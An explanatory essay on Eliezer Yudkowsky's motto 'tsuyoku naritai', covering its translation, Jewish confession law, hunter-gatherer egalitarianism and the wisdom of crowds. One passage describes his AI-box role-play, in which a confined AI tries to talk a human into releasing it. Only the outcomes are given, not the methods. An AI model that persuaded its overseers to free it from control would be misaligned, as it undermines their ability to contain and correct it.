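# "Tsuyoku naritai" ("I want to become stronger"): the rationalist motto and the arguments over it

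## What the phrase means, where it came from and how it became a motto

*Tsuyoku naritai* (強くなりたい) is Japanese for "I want to become stronger". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, made it a motto in March 2007 in two short essays about human error. His readers have since used it to name the resolve to keep reducing one's flaws, not merely admit them.

Both essays appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been writing since November 2006. By bias they meant a systematic error of judgement, such as being overconfident nearly every time, rather than random errors in both directions. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong and, according to the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), used his old blog posts as its first content. The forum became the centre of what its members call the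 rationalist community. The posts, sorted into thematic series, are known as the Sequences and later came out as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

Yudkowsky published *Tsuyoku Naritai! (I Want To Become Stronger)* on 27 March 2007 and its companion, *Tsuyoku vs. the Egalitarian Instinct*, the next day, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. In the first post he argues that admitting a flaw is worth little without a plan to reduce it, and in the second that nobody should be ashamed of surpassing others.

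### "Strong" or "stronger"?

In *tsuyoku naritai*, *tsuyoku* is the adverbial form of *tsuyoi*, "strong", which a Japanese adjective takes before the verb "become". *Nari* is the stem of that verb, *naru*, and the ending *-tai* means "want to". The phrase has no word for "I", but a plain statement in *-tai* normally expresses the speaker's own wish, so an English translator has to supply the pronoun.

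A translator also has to add the "-er", because Japanese adjectives have no comparative form. A speaker who wants to make the comparison explicit adds a separate word such as *motto*, "more" (no relation to the English word). By itself, the phrase is closer to "I want to become strong", and whether it means "stronger" depends on who is talking. Translators use both. The music wiki generasia translates the title of one pop song as "I Wanna Be Strong" (*Tsuyoku Naritai (Hirai Ken)*) and the identical Japanese title of another as "I Want to Become Stronger" (*Tsuyoku Naritai*). Tilia Bell's *Zettai Tsuyoku Narimasu*, a speech for the rationalists' winter gathering, the Secular Solstice, uses both translations within a page or so.

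Yudkowsky opts for "stronger" without comment, and his examples need it. In *Tsuyoku Naritai! (I Want To Become Stronger)* he gives four occasions for saying the phrase, all from the life of someone who plays Go, the East Asian board game. You might say it:

- on resolving to become a professional;
- after losing an important match, if you have not given up;
- after winning an important match, when you are still short of ninth dan, the top professional rank;
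- after becoming the greatest player of all time, if you think you can still do better.

A beginner who says "tsuyoku naritai" could mean only "I want to become strong", but the greatest player in history would have to mean "stronger". That second case makes the phrase useful to Yudkowsky because it shows that a person can have this wish at any level of achievement. He calls it "the will to transcendence".

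### Which Japanese works?

Yudkowsky writes in the post that "Japanese works" express the sentiment more intensely than any Western literature he has read, but he does not name one. The Go examples suggest *Hikaru no Go*, a manga that ran from 1998 to 2003 and also became an anime series. According to EBSCO's summary, a boy named Hikaru at first plays only the moves that the ghost of a Heian-era nobleman dictates to him, and only because there is money to win, but later becomes the rival of one of the strongest young players in the country. The story would fit the phrase well, but Yudkowsky is not on record as naming *Hikaru no Go*, or any other title, as his source.

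He did draw on Japanese fiction elsewhere. A reader, Gwern_Branwen, noticed "another Tsukihime quote" in his writing (*Tsukihime* is a Japanese visual novel, an illustrated interactive story) and joked that he should write an AI programmer's guide to anime. Others have filled the gap with their own favourites. Bell's is the *Pokémon* cartoon, whose hero begins by oversleeping and sending an electric creature against an opponent immune to electricity, but slowly becomes competent.

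One commenter compiled a list of Japanese songs that contain the phrase. Someone replied that a line common in fiction need not describe how real people live. That seems right. The songs confirm that the sentiment is common in Japanese popular culture, which is all that Yudkowsky's sentence about "works" requires, but they are not evidence that Japanese people strive harder than anyone else. Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that the West hears about a very selective part of Eastern culture.

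Yudkowsky traces the idea behind the motto to his religious elementary school, where he learned an Orthodox Jewish proverb that each generation is to the next as angels are to men, and the next to the previous as donkeys are to men. If God gave the whole law to Moses at Sinai, later rabbis can only lose knowledge in passing it on. They therefore cannot overrule the ancient rabbis who permitted eating a worm found in an apple in the belief that the apple had generated it. Yudkowsky remembers thinking as a child that science gains knowledge in every generation, so it must overtake the Torah sooner or later, wherever the two began. The Japanese phrase comes directly after this story in the post. It gave him a short name for a conviction he already had, that the direction of change matters more than the starting point.

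### The levels above the motto

Eighteen months later, in posts of 7 and 8 October 2008, Yudkowsky ranked three virtues above *tsuyoku naritai*. The lowest of the three is *isshokenmei*, making an all-out effort. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, he says the word originally meant the loyalty a samurai offered in return for his position, and later came to mean trying as if one's life were at stake. It can be written with the characters for "one place" or "one life". According to a source he cites, the "one place" form means an all-out effort on a single point, and the "one life" form means an effort that lasts a lifetime.

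What *isshokenmei* adds to the motto is intensity. A person can sincerely want to improve, do a little, and stop there; as Yudkowsky puts it, "The slightest effort suffices to convince ourselves that we have done our best." His example is Robert Aumann, the Nobel laureate who proved that ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs cannot agree to disagree, and who is also a believing Orthodox Jew. Yudkowsky, an atheist, takes this as proof that knowing the mathematics of probability is not enough, and that rising above Aumann's level takes a desperate effort to be rational. (A reader who does not share his view of religion will want a different example.)

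He admires Japanese for having a compact word for this, and says a parent might use it in earnest to a student before exams. A commenter who appears to have lived in Japan was unimpressed, describing *isshokenmei* as a rote expression that children hear from nursery school on and that has long since lost any deep meaning. In the commenter's experience, a parent who uses it is saying little more than "Try your best". This is one person's impression, but it fits modern Japanese usage, in which the word describes working hard at nearly anything. The virtue Yudkowsky describes is still a virtue, but it owes less to samurai tradition than his essay suggests.

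Yudkowsky ranks extraordinary effort above desperate effort. Anyone who can summon willpower for thirty seconds can make a desperate effort and lift more than usual. Lifting a truck takes an extraordinary effort, because straining harder will not work. The lifter has to try something that school never taught and that other people may not expect or understand. Yudkowsky supports the distinction by comparing countries. Japan has the desperate efforts, he argues, but it also has the proverb about the nail that sticks up getting hammered down, and it had not overtaken American science. This comparison is the weakest part of the essay, and the truck example makes the point without it. One commenter objected that Japan was well ahead of America in patents relative to population. Others answered that patents are a poor measure of innovation, because countries differ in what they patent and in how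 finely they divide it up. Neither side had numbers that could show how a proverb affects a nation's science.

Yudkowsky also calls the extraordinary effort the more dangerous of the two, because it can hurt other people. Someone who strains too hard at a weight may tear a muscle, but someone whose creative idea for moving the truck goes wrong could blow it up, along with any bystanders. He contrasts a businessman who works desperately for profit to avoid bankruptcy with one who goes to extraordinary lengths for profit to hide an embezzlement. He also recalls a friend of his younger brother who wanted to change the rules of a game because ordinary rules were boring. Yudkowsky told him to break rules only for an overwhelmingly good reason, and that doing so would bring enough trouble for a lifetime.

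Yudkowsky still thinks most people err on the side of caution. People told him it was futile to work on "Friendly AI", his term for safe and benevolent artificial intelligence, because corporations or armies would build the first systems for their own purposes. It struck him that they believed this and did not consider trying for another outcome. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky also held that Friendly AI had to be right on the first attempt, which would seem to favour slow and careful work over bold departures. Somebody replied by asking whether anyone masters the blade without beginning to cut. The response was that if a single slip with the sword almost certainly cost you a leg, you would practise with a foam sword until you were a master.

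The top level has an English name, "shut up and do the impossible". By "impossible" Yudkowsky means that the person facing the problem can see no way to do it, not that a proof rules it out, and a year or five of study may change that impression. *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* illustrates this with his AI-box experiments, a role-playing game in which he played an AI shut inside a computer and tried, by typed conversation alone, to persuade another person to let him out. The other player could win by continuing to refuse. Yudkowsky won the first two games, for stakes of $10 and $20, and has never revealed how.

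The earlier virtues fall short, in the game and well beyond it, because a person can succeed at making an extraordinary effort and still be in the box. At the top level, the aim is to get out rather than to try. Yudkowsky asks the solver to intend to solve the problem, but not to believe that they will succeed. They should keep in mind every reason to expect failure, because anyone who forgets those reasons will seize on a false solution. Whether a person can intend something while seeing no way to do it is debatable, and Yudkowsky admits that the combination produces "an awful tension".

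He writes that *tsuyoku naritai* is already more stressful than being content with who you are, and that each step up is more stressful still. When people began to offer him thousands of dollars to play, he took on three more AI-box games. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. The defeats wrecked him for two days. He advises keeping "shut up and do the impossible" for very special occasions.

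These later essays also expose an assumption in the original motto, that there will be a next time. Becoming a little stronger each time works for a Go player who has lost a match and can play another. Yudkowsky says of the box that you could play once and do better on a second try, but that "sometimes a single failure isn't acceptable".

### From blog post to watchword

The post found readers at once. By 28 March 2007 people were already commenting on its closing lines at the economics site Econlib (2007), which had quoted them. When LessWrong was getting under way, Yudkowsky linked to the post from *About Less Wrong*, which GreaterWrong dates to 23 February 2009, and on 15 March a member, Vladimir Nesov, opened a discussion under the title *In What Ways Have You Become Stronger?*

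The forum's wiki had an entry on the phrase by 22 May 2009, according to the revision history of LessWrong's *Tsuyoku Naritai*. The entry's text, preserved in an archived copy of LessWrong's *Tsuyoku naritai*, is Yudkowsky's paragraph on the Japanese words and the Go player, copied from the post. It omits his case against idle confession and his defence of surpassing others, so anyone who learned the phrase from the wiki learned a slogan about self-improvement and had to follow the links to find the arguments. Members who reread the Sequences together in 2011 used a fuller summary, reproduced in *Seq Rerun: Tsuyoku Naritai! (I Want To Become Stronger)*, which warns of the temptation to take pride in confessing.

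In the collected book, the two posts of March 2007 open the part called *Challenging the Difficult*, on what it takes to solve a very hard problem. The essays on extraordinary effort and on doing the impossible come sixth and seventh, so the book presents the levels in order. LessWrong's current topic page, *Tsuyoku Naritai*, shows 351 points from readers' votes for the original post and 96 for its companion. It also lists an episode of a "becoming stronger" podcast from about 2019, which took the Japanese phrase as its title.

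One reader had a bracelet made with "Tsuyoku Naritai" on one side and "Kaizen", the Japanese business term for continuous small improvements, on the other, and wore it in place of a Sikh kara or a Christian "What would Jesus do?" band. Bell turned the phrase into a promise for the Solstice speech, *zettai tsuyoku narimasu* ("you will definitely become stronger"). Bell, who had been on academic probation in college and later graduated from a programming course, offered it as comfort to people who feel they are not strong yet. The promise is kinder than Yudkowsky's phrase and also bolder, because *tsuyoku naritai* only states a wish.

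The phrase was still in use nearly two decades later. Alice Blair's *Absorbing Your Friends' Powers* (January 2025) is listed under the motto on the forum's topic page, and John Wentworth's *Orienting Toward Wizard Power* (May 2025), an essay on gaining practical abilities, links to the original post. By then some writers had dropped the Japanese. In March 2026 *Probably you won't be able to perform a data-driven habit stacking*, a post about how hard it is to tell whether a herbal tea improves one's sleep, called that difficulty a roadblock "on the path to becoming stronger", with only a link to Yudkowsky's essay to show that the phrase was a motto.

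## Admitting flaws or reducing them

Most of the post that introduced the motto is about Judaism. Yudkowsky uses a ritual from the religion he grew up in as an example of people admitting their faults and stopping there, and he thinks people who study bias risk doing the same.

### From Sinai to "we are all biased"

The argument in *Tsuyoku Naritai! (I Want To Become Stronger)* starts with Yudkowsky's childhood comparison of Torah and science. Scientists can learn more about the world by experiment, but nobody can use an experiment to discover more of a law handed down from Sinai. Yudkowsky concludes that knowledge resting on authority can only shrink, while inquiry adds to knowledge.

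Yudkowsky then turns to Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement, when congregations recite the Ashamnu, a confession in Hebrew alphabetical order that begins *ashamnu, bagadnu, gazalnu* ("we have acted shamefully, we have betrayed, we have stolen"). Worshippers strike themselves over the heart at each word, and someone who stole nothing all year still says *gazalnu* with the same gesture. The confession does not end with a promise to do better next year, and he thinks the day is about confessing sins rather than reducing them.

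"We are all biased, we are all irrational" can become the same kind of recital. His answer is "Fine. Now tell me how you plan to become less biased".

He also thinks a recital like this can make things worse, and he tells an old Jewish joke to show how. During Yom Kippur, a rabbi throws himself to the floor and cries, "God, I am nothing before you!" The cantor does the same. When the janitor at the back does it too, the rabbi nudges the cantor and whispers, "Look who thinks he's nothing." The rabbi treats humility as a mark of rank, so he resents the janitor for claiming it.

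The same can happen with bias. If I am proud of knowing my flaws, losing one leaves me with less to be proud of, so I have a reason to keep it and to dislike anyone who offers a way to fix it. Yudkowsky imagines us asking that person, "Do you think to set yourself above us?" or shaking our heads and deciding that they must not be very self-aware.

This is a plausible account of motives, but Yudkowsky gives no evidence of how often it happens. One commenter drew the general lesson that people should beware of pride in a subgoal that is worth little without the goal. Another had written a book, drafted query letters and sent them to agents, but none of it felt like progress because the book was still unpublished. A little more pride in those early steps would have helped. Admitting a flaw is also an early step, and a person who gets no credit for it may never go on to reduce the flaw.

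Yudkowsky says nobody should confess to being as flawed as he is without also telling him how they plan to improve. The plan only has to move you a step forward, not remove every flaw, but he doesn't say what counts as a plan. When LessWrong members reread the post in 2011, one proposed that whenever you notice a possible improvement, you should at least think about it for five minutes, weigh the pros and cons, and firmly decide to pursue, reject or shelve it. Under this proposal, pursuing it also requires a concrete next action.

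### What a plan adds to an admission

A hypothetical forecaster reviews her records and finds 50 claims that she had put at 90%. If she were well calibrated, meaning that her confidence matched how often she was right, about 45 of them would have come true. Only 35 did, or 70%. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because if each claim had an independent 90% chance, she would do this badly less than once in ten thousand tries.

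A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim came true, 0 if it did not), then average the squares over all the claims. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | 35 true claims | 15 false claims | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 × 0.1² = 0.35 | 15 × 0.9² = 12.15 | 12.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 35 × 0.3² = 3.15 | 15 × 0.7² = 7.35 | 10.50 | 0.21 |

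At 90%, nearly all of her penalty comes from the 15 failures. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, so her overconfidence cancelled out any benefit to her score from what she knew about these claims.

Suppose she now says, "I'm overconfident, like everybody else", and changes nothing. She will put the next 50 claims at 90%, and if they turn out like the last 50, she will score 0.25 again. Suppose instead she plans to write down 70% whenever a claim feels like 90%, and to count again after 50 more. She will score better than she would have at 90% if fewer than 40 of the new claims come true, and she can use the count to decide whether to adjust again.

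The example also shows that Yudkowsky's rule is a little too strict. If the forecaster publishes her record but makes no plan to improve, her readers can still mark her 90s down to 70s. A precise admission is useful to other people even when the person making it does nothing, whereas "We are all overconfident" gives them no number to correct by. Perhaps the rule is meant only for vague admissions, since it is aimed at someone who claims to be "just as flawed" as the listener.

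### What Jewish law asks of a confession

Yudkowsky is right that the Ashamnu contains no promise to improve, but Jewish law requires one. Maimonides, in *The Laws of Repentance* (1:1), part of his twelfth-century code of Jewish law, says that anyone who repents of a sin must confess it to God in words. In the wording he gives, the sinner names the deed, expresses regret and embarrassment, and then says, in one English translation, "I promise never to repeat this act again."

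The second chapter is more demanding. At 2:2, in the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the sinner has to stop sinning, put the sin out of mind and resolve wholeheartedly not to go back to it. He must call God to witness that he will never repeat it, and say aloud what he has resolved. In the next paragraph, Maimonides says that someone who confesses without resolving to stop is like someone who takes a purifying bath while still holding the unclean creature that made the bath necessary. The comparison illustrates Yudkowsky's point better than the janitor does.

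Maimonides even judges repentance by its results. It is complete when the person is in the same situation again, still able and tempted to sin, and does not. *Teshuvah Chapter 2*, the Hasidic movement Chabad's commentary on this chapter (*teshuvah* is Hebrew for repentance), gives the example of Nathan bar Ukvah, who wanted a married woman so badly that he fell ill. When she lost her money, she offered to give in to him in exchange for a loan. He eagerly lent her the money, but when she came to him, he sent her home untouched. The forecaster's next 50 claims are the same kind of test.

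Other Jewish texts rule out confession as a substitute for change. The Mishnah, the rabbinic law collection of about 200 CE, warns that someone who says "I will sin, and then repent" will get no opportunity to repent. It adds, in Sefaria's translation, that Yom Kippur does not atone for a wrong against a neighbour until the wrongdoer appeases the neighbour. The Chabad commentary cites a medieval authority for the view that a thief's confession is useless until he has paid back what he took.

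A resolution to change is not quite a plan for changing. A forecaster who vowed never to be overconfident again would have done much of what Maimonides asks in 2:2, but Yudkowsky would want to know how the forecaster meant to keep the vow. Maimonides does go on to suggest methods, such as keeping far away from whatever tempted you or moving to another place.

The best explanation for why the Ashamnu makes everyone confess to everything is that the congregation confesses together, as "we". In Sefaria's *Laws of Repentence Ch.1*, Maimonides describes the high priest confessing over the scapegoat on behalf of the whole people, and the Ashamnu is also a confession on behalf of a people. A worshipper who stole nothing says "we have stolen" because someone in the community did, and the rest may have looked away or profited from it. A worshipper who left the word out would be claiming to have had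 no part in the theft.

The shared list also protects the guilty. Because everyone says *gazalnu*, a thief can say it aloud and mean it without revealing to his neighbours that he has stolen.

The ancient rabbis debated a similar question, according to the Chabad commentary. Rabbi Yehudah ben Bava wanted penitents to name each sin, while Rabbi Akiva accepted a general confession. Medieval commentators explained the disagreement as a trade-off. Naming the sin causes more shame, and so deeper repentance, but it also makes people wonder what else you have done. Maimonides sided with ben Bava. The *Shulchan Aruch*, a sixteenth-century code that became standard, follows Akiva's view. Jews also recite a longer alphabetical list, the Al Chet, meant to mention every possible sin. Yudkowsky wants people to say exactly what is wrong with them, which puts him closer to ben Bava and Maimonides.

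If Yudkowsky misread the ritual, he can no longer use Judaism as his example of a tradition content to confess flaws without trying to reduce them. He may still be right about many of the people in the synagogue, since Maimonides would hardly have needed his comparison with the bath if everyone who confessed meant to stop.

According to the Chabad commentary, even an empty confession does some good, because the embarrassment may lead the person to give up the sin later. Yudkowsky expects it to produce pride instead. A remark in the Talmud supports him, saying that someone who publicly confesses a sin against God seems not to be embarrassed by it. Further texts won't settle the disagreement without experiments on self-criticism.

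Yudkowsky's case against "we are all biased" doesn't depend on the Ashamnu. The forecaster's score is 0.25 regardless of how Jews observe Yom Kippur. If anything, the correction makes the rationalists' recital look worse, because their recital has the communal "we" without a body of law requiring each person to name the fault and stop committing it.

### Angels, men and donkeys

A commenter studying to become an Orthodox rabbi also objected to Yudkowsky's account of why later rabbis defer to earlier ones, calling it a major mistake, though a common one even among rabbis with 40 or 50 years of experience. According to the student, God gave Moses the written law together with oral explanations of what it covered. Later rabbis lost the reasons for many of these oral laws, and some never had stated reasons, so the rabbis of roughly 1,500 to 2,200 years ago tried to work out the reasons from what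 they knew. If their biology was wrong, as it was about worms in apples, their explanation fails but the law may still be sound.

According to the student, later rabbis defer to earlier ones for a separate reason. Judging the law well takes piety and trust in God as well as intelligence. Piety declines over the generations, and nobody can tell which generation is more intelligent, so later rabbis usually do not overrule earlier ones. The student granted that an Orthodox background might bias this view.

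This replaces a decline in information with a decline in piety, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's complaint. If a ruling can stand even when the reason given for it fails, no discovery about worms will count against the ruling, which is close to his original objection.

The proverb about angels and donkeys is a version of a saying in the Talmud (Shabbat 112b), which a collection of texts on Sefaria cites in connection with the "decline of the generations". The Talmud says that if the earlier sages were like angels, then we are like men, and if they were like men, then we are like donkeys. This conditional saying expresses reverence, but Yudkowsky's school taught it to him as a fixed ratio between every generation and the next. The same collection includes a 1999 mailing-list discussion in which someone asks how far printing affects the decline. That is a good question for Yudkowsky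 too, since a printed book does not degrade at each retelling.

Maimonides did not believe in the decline. In *Maimonides on the Decline of the Generations*, Menachem Kellner argues that Maimonides considered the ancient rabbis and their successors equal in ability, though not in legal authority. Maimonides upheld the Talmudic rabbis' authority over the law but left people free to inquire into science and philosophy. He also allowed a later court to overturn an earlier court's interpretation of the Torah if it saw reason to.

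That raises the question of why the rabbis of the Talmud did not contradict those of the Mishnah. Joseph Karo, who wrote the *Shulchan Aruch*, answered in his commentary on Maimonides that they had accepted a rule not to. On this view, deference is a convention, like a judge following precedent, and doesn't imply that the earlier rabbis knew more. Rabbi Michael Abraham discusses both men's views in a lecture, *The Path of Halacha*.

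Yudkowsky described one real strand of Orthodox Jewish belief as if it were the whole. One commenter said that belief in an infallible Talmud gained force only in the late 1500s, but that some ultra-Orthodox leaders today hold that mice can generate spontaneously, because the classical sources say so.

### Does moving forward get you there?

Yudkowsky's childhood conclusion that science must overtake Torah does not follow, even if he was right about the losses and gains. In the invented numbers below, each change is half the one before.

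| Generation | Torah | Science | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 35 | 45 |
| 2 | 70 | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 65 | 46.25 | 18.75 |
| Limit | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Torah declines forever and science advances forever, but science never catches up. Over all the generations, Torah loses a total of 40 points and science gains 30, so the gap shrinks from 80 points toward 10.

For science to win from any starting point, its gains and Torah's losses must eventually add up to more than any initial gap. A minimum gain per generation is enough. If science gained at least one point each generation, it would pass 100 after 80 generations, even if Torah lost nothing. Shrinking gains can also be enough if they shrink slowly. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any total, although reaching 80 points that way would take more than 10³⁴ generations.

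Science isn't necessarily stuck below some ceiling, and biologists overtook the ancient rabbis on worms long ago. But the argument doesn't show that science "must" overtake them. The comparison also assumes that science and the rabbinic tradition accumulate the same kind of knowledge. Maimonides, who separated legal authority from scientific inquiry, would have disagreed.

Yudkowsky draws a personal moral from the race: "So long as you keep moving forward you will reach your destination". But with the same numbers, someone who has 100 miles to go and covers 30 on the first day, 15 on the second, 7.5 on the third and so on will move forward every day and never get past 60. Yudkowsky is right that you will never arrive if you stop. His advice at the end of the post to take one more step is also sound, because he promises only that you will be better than you were.

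Skills often improve in shrinking steps. The blog essay *Mediocratopia* (2021) gives the example of a writer whose first short story takes 10 days, the next 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. By the fifth story, typing speed is probably the limit. Real improvement, according to the essay, looks more like a staircase. Another blog post, *Underestimating the inductive step* (2016), warns that early progress misleads people because they usually start near the point where gains come most easily. It recommends asking what level you would be happy to reach and what a realistic plan for getting there would be, instead of how much you can improve per day.

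The forecaster soon meets a limit of this kind. If 70% of her claims keep coming true and she gives them all the same probability, her best possible score is 0.21, however honestly she admits her overconfidence. To do better, she has to learn which claims are more likely to be true. Suppose she checks the evidence and sorts her claims into 30 strong ones and 20 weak ones, and 27 of the strong claims and 8 of the weak ones come true. If she gives the strong claims a probability of 90% and the weak ones 40%, her average score falls to 0.15.

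## Surpassing others, modesty and trust in the majority

Anyone who keeps reducing their flaws will eventually have fewer than most people. Yudkowsky discusses this in *Tsuyoku vs. the Egalitarian Instinct*. Among most hunter-gatherers, he writes, a hunter who brings in a spectacular kill plays it down to avoid envy. He thinks a similar fear of standing out can stop people from improving today.

Someone who starts below average may improve for a while without overtaking most people. But anyone who aims to do their best will eventually have to aim above the average. People who are ashamed of that, or who can't admit to themselves that they have done better than others, will stop at the median, which Yudkowsky calls "your concrete wall". The shame could stop them even earlier, because even below the median there is nearly always someone they would have to intend to beat.

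Yudkowsky concedes that taking pride in beating others may be unhealthy, though he finds it a useful motivator. Such competition may be a zero-sum game, but so is Go, which nobody wants to abolish. He also accepts that it may be wise to play down a success: "People may forgive a touchdown, but not dancing in the end zone." He allows that you can pretend in public to be as much of a sinner as everyone else, but thinks that in private you should keep saying *tsuyoku*, if only in a whisper, and set yourself a higher target. Your rank doesn't matter, he argues, because "life is not graded on a curve", and he expects someone to surpass him too.

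When the LessWrong member badger (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Tsuyoku vs. the Egalitarian Instinct*, reopened the post for discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out another obstacle to improvement. People feel entitled to small errors because everyone makes them, so they give up the gradual improvement that comes from correcting one after another. A forecaster whose 90% claims come true 85% of the time might settle for that because most people do worse. She would be taking what is normal as her standard, rather than holding back out of shame at being better than others.

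### Do hunter-gatherers hold one another down?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on three claims: hunter-gatherers have norms against standing out, these norms reflect an instinct, and the instinct now holds back self-improvement. The evidence for the norms is good, at least in some societies. The evidence for an instinct is mixed, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence that it holds back self-improvement.

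The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied both chimpanzees and people, gave an influential account of the norms in his 1999 book *Hierarchy in the Forest*. He argues that humans lived more or less as equals until about 12,000 years ago. The African great apes, our closest relatives, have marked hierarchies, and people seek status too, but in a hunting band the weaker members join forces to put down anyone who tries to dominate them. Boehm calls this "a bizarre type of political hierarchy", with the weak on top. This would explain the hunter's modesty. Feeding the whole band brings him prestige that could help him gain power, so he has to show that he isn't trying to use it.

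Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, looked for such practices in an archive of anthropologists' reports. They searched for passages about leadership, status, wealth and social control among African hunter-gatherers, and found 666 paragraphs in 73 documents. The paragraphs covered four groups that probably share no recent ancestry: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo, the San of southern Africa, and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania. Thomson then noted whether each paragraph affirmed or denied any of six ways of keeping people equal:

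- moving away from domineering people;
- letting everyone use the land and learn every task;
- sharing food and goods;
- having leaders who can advise but not command;
- deciding things together;
- enforcing modesty and cooperation by ridicule, gossip or exile.

After she set aside 123 paragraphs that mentioned none of these, 543 remained. A second person coded a tenth of the paragraphs and agreed with her 81.4% of the time.

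The Hadza, Mbuti and San all consider arrogance dangerous. San hunters speak quietly and understate the size of their kill, and one San people, the !Xun, use their word for "chief" to mock each other. The Okiek, whose family lines hold rights over tracts of land, do less to keep people equal. So Yudkowsky's modest hunter exists, but he may be less common than "usually" implies. When the researchers first searched the archive for hunter-gatherers worldwide, most of the paragraphs they read described some kind of hierarchy. They then chose Africa partly because its groups were famous for equality. They also cite other scholars who think that today's hunter-gatherers, many of them pushed onto poor land, may be a bad guide to the distant past, when some groups settled, stored food and had ranks.

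A norm can be very common without being an instinct. The Datoga, herders who trade and intermarry with the Hadza, have formal leaders, and their family heads pass property and position to their sons. When some !Xun settled in one place, they too developed central leaders and differences in wealth. If an instinct for equality lies behind the hunter's modesty, it gives way rather easily when people change how they live. Boehm's own account fits a dislike of being dominated better than a wish for everyone to be equal.

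Yudkowsky's co-blogger Robin Hanson raises further doubts in *Are Humans Egalitarian?* He accepts that sharing, mockery of the powerful and similar practices often reduced inequality, but says people took part mainly for other reasons. Each practice reduced only a few kinds of inequality, and different societies had different practices. Hanson concludes that humans have no general norm of equality. He is arguing against people who think modern life makes us unhappy because it is too unequal for our nature, and who want governments to redistribute more. Yudkowsky worries instead that our nature makes us too reluctant to get ahead, but he relies on the same egalitarian instinct. If Hanson is right, both arguments lose much of their support.

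Modesty can also be a sign of inequality. *Opposing a hierarchy does not imply egalitarianism*, a post on LessWrong, compares the hunter to a school pupil who hides a talent for maths. The athletes are on top and bully anyone who seems to be rising above their place, but an observer might conclude that pupils dislike hierarchies. Perhaps hunters are modest because they fear the tribe's fighters. A commenter replied that hunter-gatherers can't support a separate class of fighters, and Thomson and colleagues found no chiefs with the power to command in any of their four groups. The comparison is probably wrong about the San, but it describes some schools well, and fear of bullying can make clever pupils there hide their talent even if they have no instinct for equality.

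The hunter in Yudkowsky's example killed a large animal and then played down the achievement, so he didn't stop at the median. Thomson and colleagues report that people press men to hunt, respect those who do it well and think freeloaders lazy, so the norm mostly restrains boasting and bossing. The best support for Yudkowsky is a report that a successful !Xun hunter may stop hunting for a while to let other men get the attention, and rely on people he has shared with before. A modern person might hold back in the same way, but about half of any group is already above its median, so reluctance to surpass others clearly doesn't stop everybody. Showing that it stops many would require finding people who wanted to improve, could have done so, and gave up because they were about to overtake their friends.

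Yudkowsky's advice does not depend on the anthropology, because shame about doing better than others can hold you back whether you inherited it or learned it from classmates. His remedy, to be modest in public and ambitious in private, is similar to what the San hunter already does.

### The majority and the jar of beans

Hal Finney, a programmer who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, had a different reason not to aim above the average. In a comment on the first *tsuyoku naritai* post, he asked how the motto compared with majoritarianism, the policy of adopting the average or majority opinion instead of relying on one's own judgement. He had defended this policy about a week earlier in *Philosophical Majoritarianism*. Another blogger discussed that post in *Believing in the Majority* on 20 March 2007.

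Finney admits that his judgement is deeply flawed and that he may not even be able to see his own biases. Like someone in a twelve-step programme, he then turns to a higher power, which for him is the collective wisdom of humanity. He makes the average opinion his default and would depart from it only for very strong reasons, which meets Yudkowsky's demand that a confession come with a plan. Finding his own view sound isn't reason enough, because overconfident people find their views sound too.

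His favourite evidence was a 2007 experiment in which Michael Mauboussin asked 73 students at Columbia Business School to guess how many jelly beans were in a jar. The jar held 1,116. The guesses ranged from 250 to 4,100 and were off by about 700 on average, according to *Ignoring the Wisdom of Crowds*. But the average guess was 1,151, about 3% too high, and only two students came closer.

Four invented guesses at the same jar show how this can happen. Their average is 1,150.

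| Guess | Error (from 1,116) | Error squared | Distance from the average (1,150) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −216 | 46,656 | −250 | 62,500 |
| 1,000 | −116 | 13,456 | −150 | 22,500 |
| 1,300 | +184 | 33,856 | +150 | 22,500 |
| 1,400 | +284 | 80,656 | +250 | 62,500 |
| Average | +34 | 43,656 | 0 | 42,500 |

The average guess is 34 beans too high, so its squared error is 1,156. This equals the average squared error of the individuals (43,656) minus the spread of their guesses (42,500). Each person's error is the shared error of 34 beans plus the difference between that person's guess and the average. These differences cancel out when you average the guesses, leaving only the shared error.

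The same subtraction works for any set of guesses, however bad. If all four people had guessed 1,000 beans higher, the spread would still be 42,500, but the average would be off by 1,034, and two of the four would have done better alone. Yudkowsky made this point about the real class. By arithmetic, the average must have a smaller squared error than a typical student, but this doesn't explain why the students had almost no error in common.

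Finney also claimed that fewer than half of people can be closer to the truth than the average opinion. This is correct if opinions form a symmetrical bell curve, as he assumed, because only people on the truth's side of the peak can beat the average. It can fail when a few people guess wildly. If the true number is 1,100 and four people guess 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 9,000, the average is 3,075, and three of them would do worse by adopting it. Something like this seems to have happened when researchers asked 144 Swiss students how many assaults their country had in 2006. *The wisdom of statistically manipulated crowds* reports that the average answer was 135,051 and the true figure was 9,272. The average was less than 100% off on only one of the study's six questions. A majoritarian could use the median instead, which a few wild guesses barely move, but has to know when to switch.

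In *The Error of Crowds* (1 April 2007), Yudkowsky also objected that averaging looks good partly because we square the errors. Suppose two students guess 100 and 900 beans too high, and each loses marks equal to the square root of the error. They lose 10 and 30, or 20 on average. If both switch to their average guess, which is 500 too high, each loses about 22. The example is correct but unusual. As Finney replied, if the penalty is the size of the error, averaging helps when people miss on both sides and does no harm when they all miss on the same side.

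### If everyone deferred

Yudkowsky's main reply to Finney in the comments was that majoritarians depend on other people to do the thinking. If everyone adopted the average belief, nobody would add any information, and the belief would drift a little each time people passed it on. This repeats his childhood complaint about the Torah. He also said that a majoritarian who reaches the level of the average hits "a brick wall", because the policy forbids aiming any higher.

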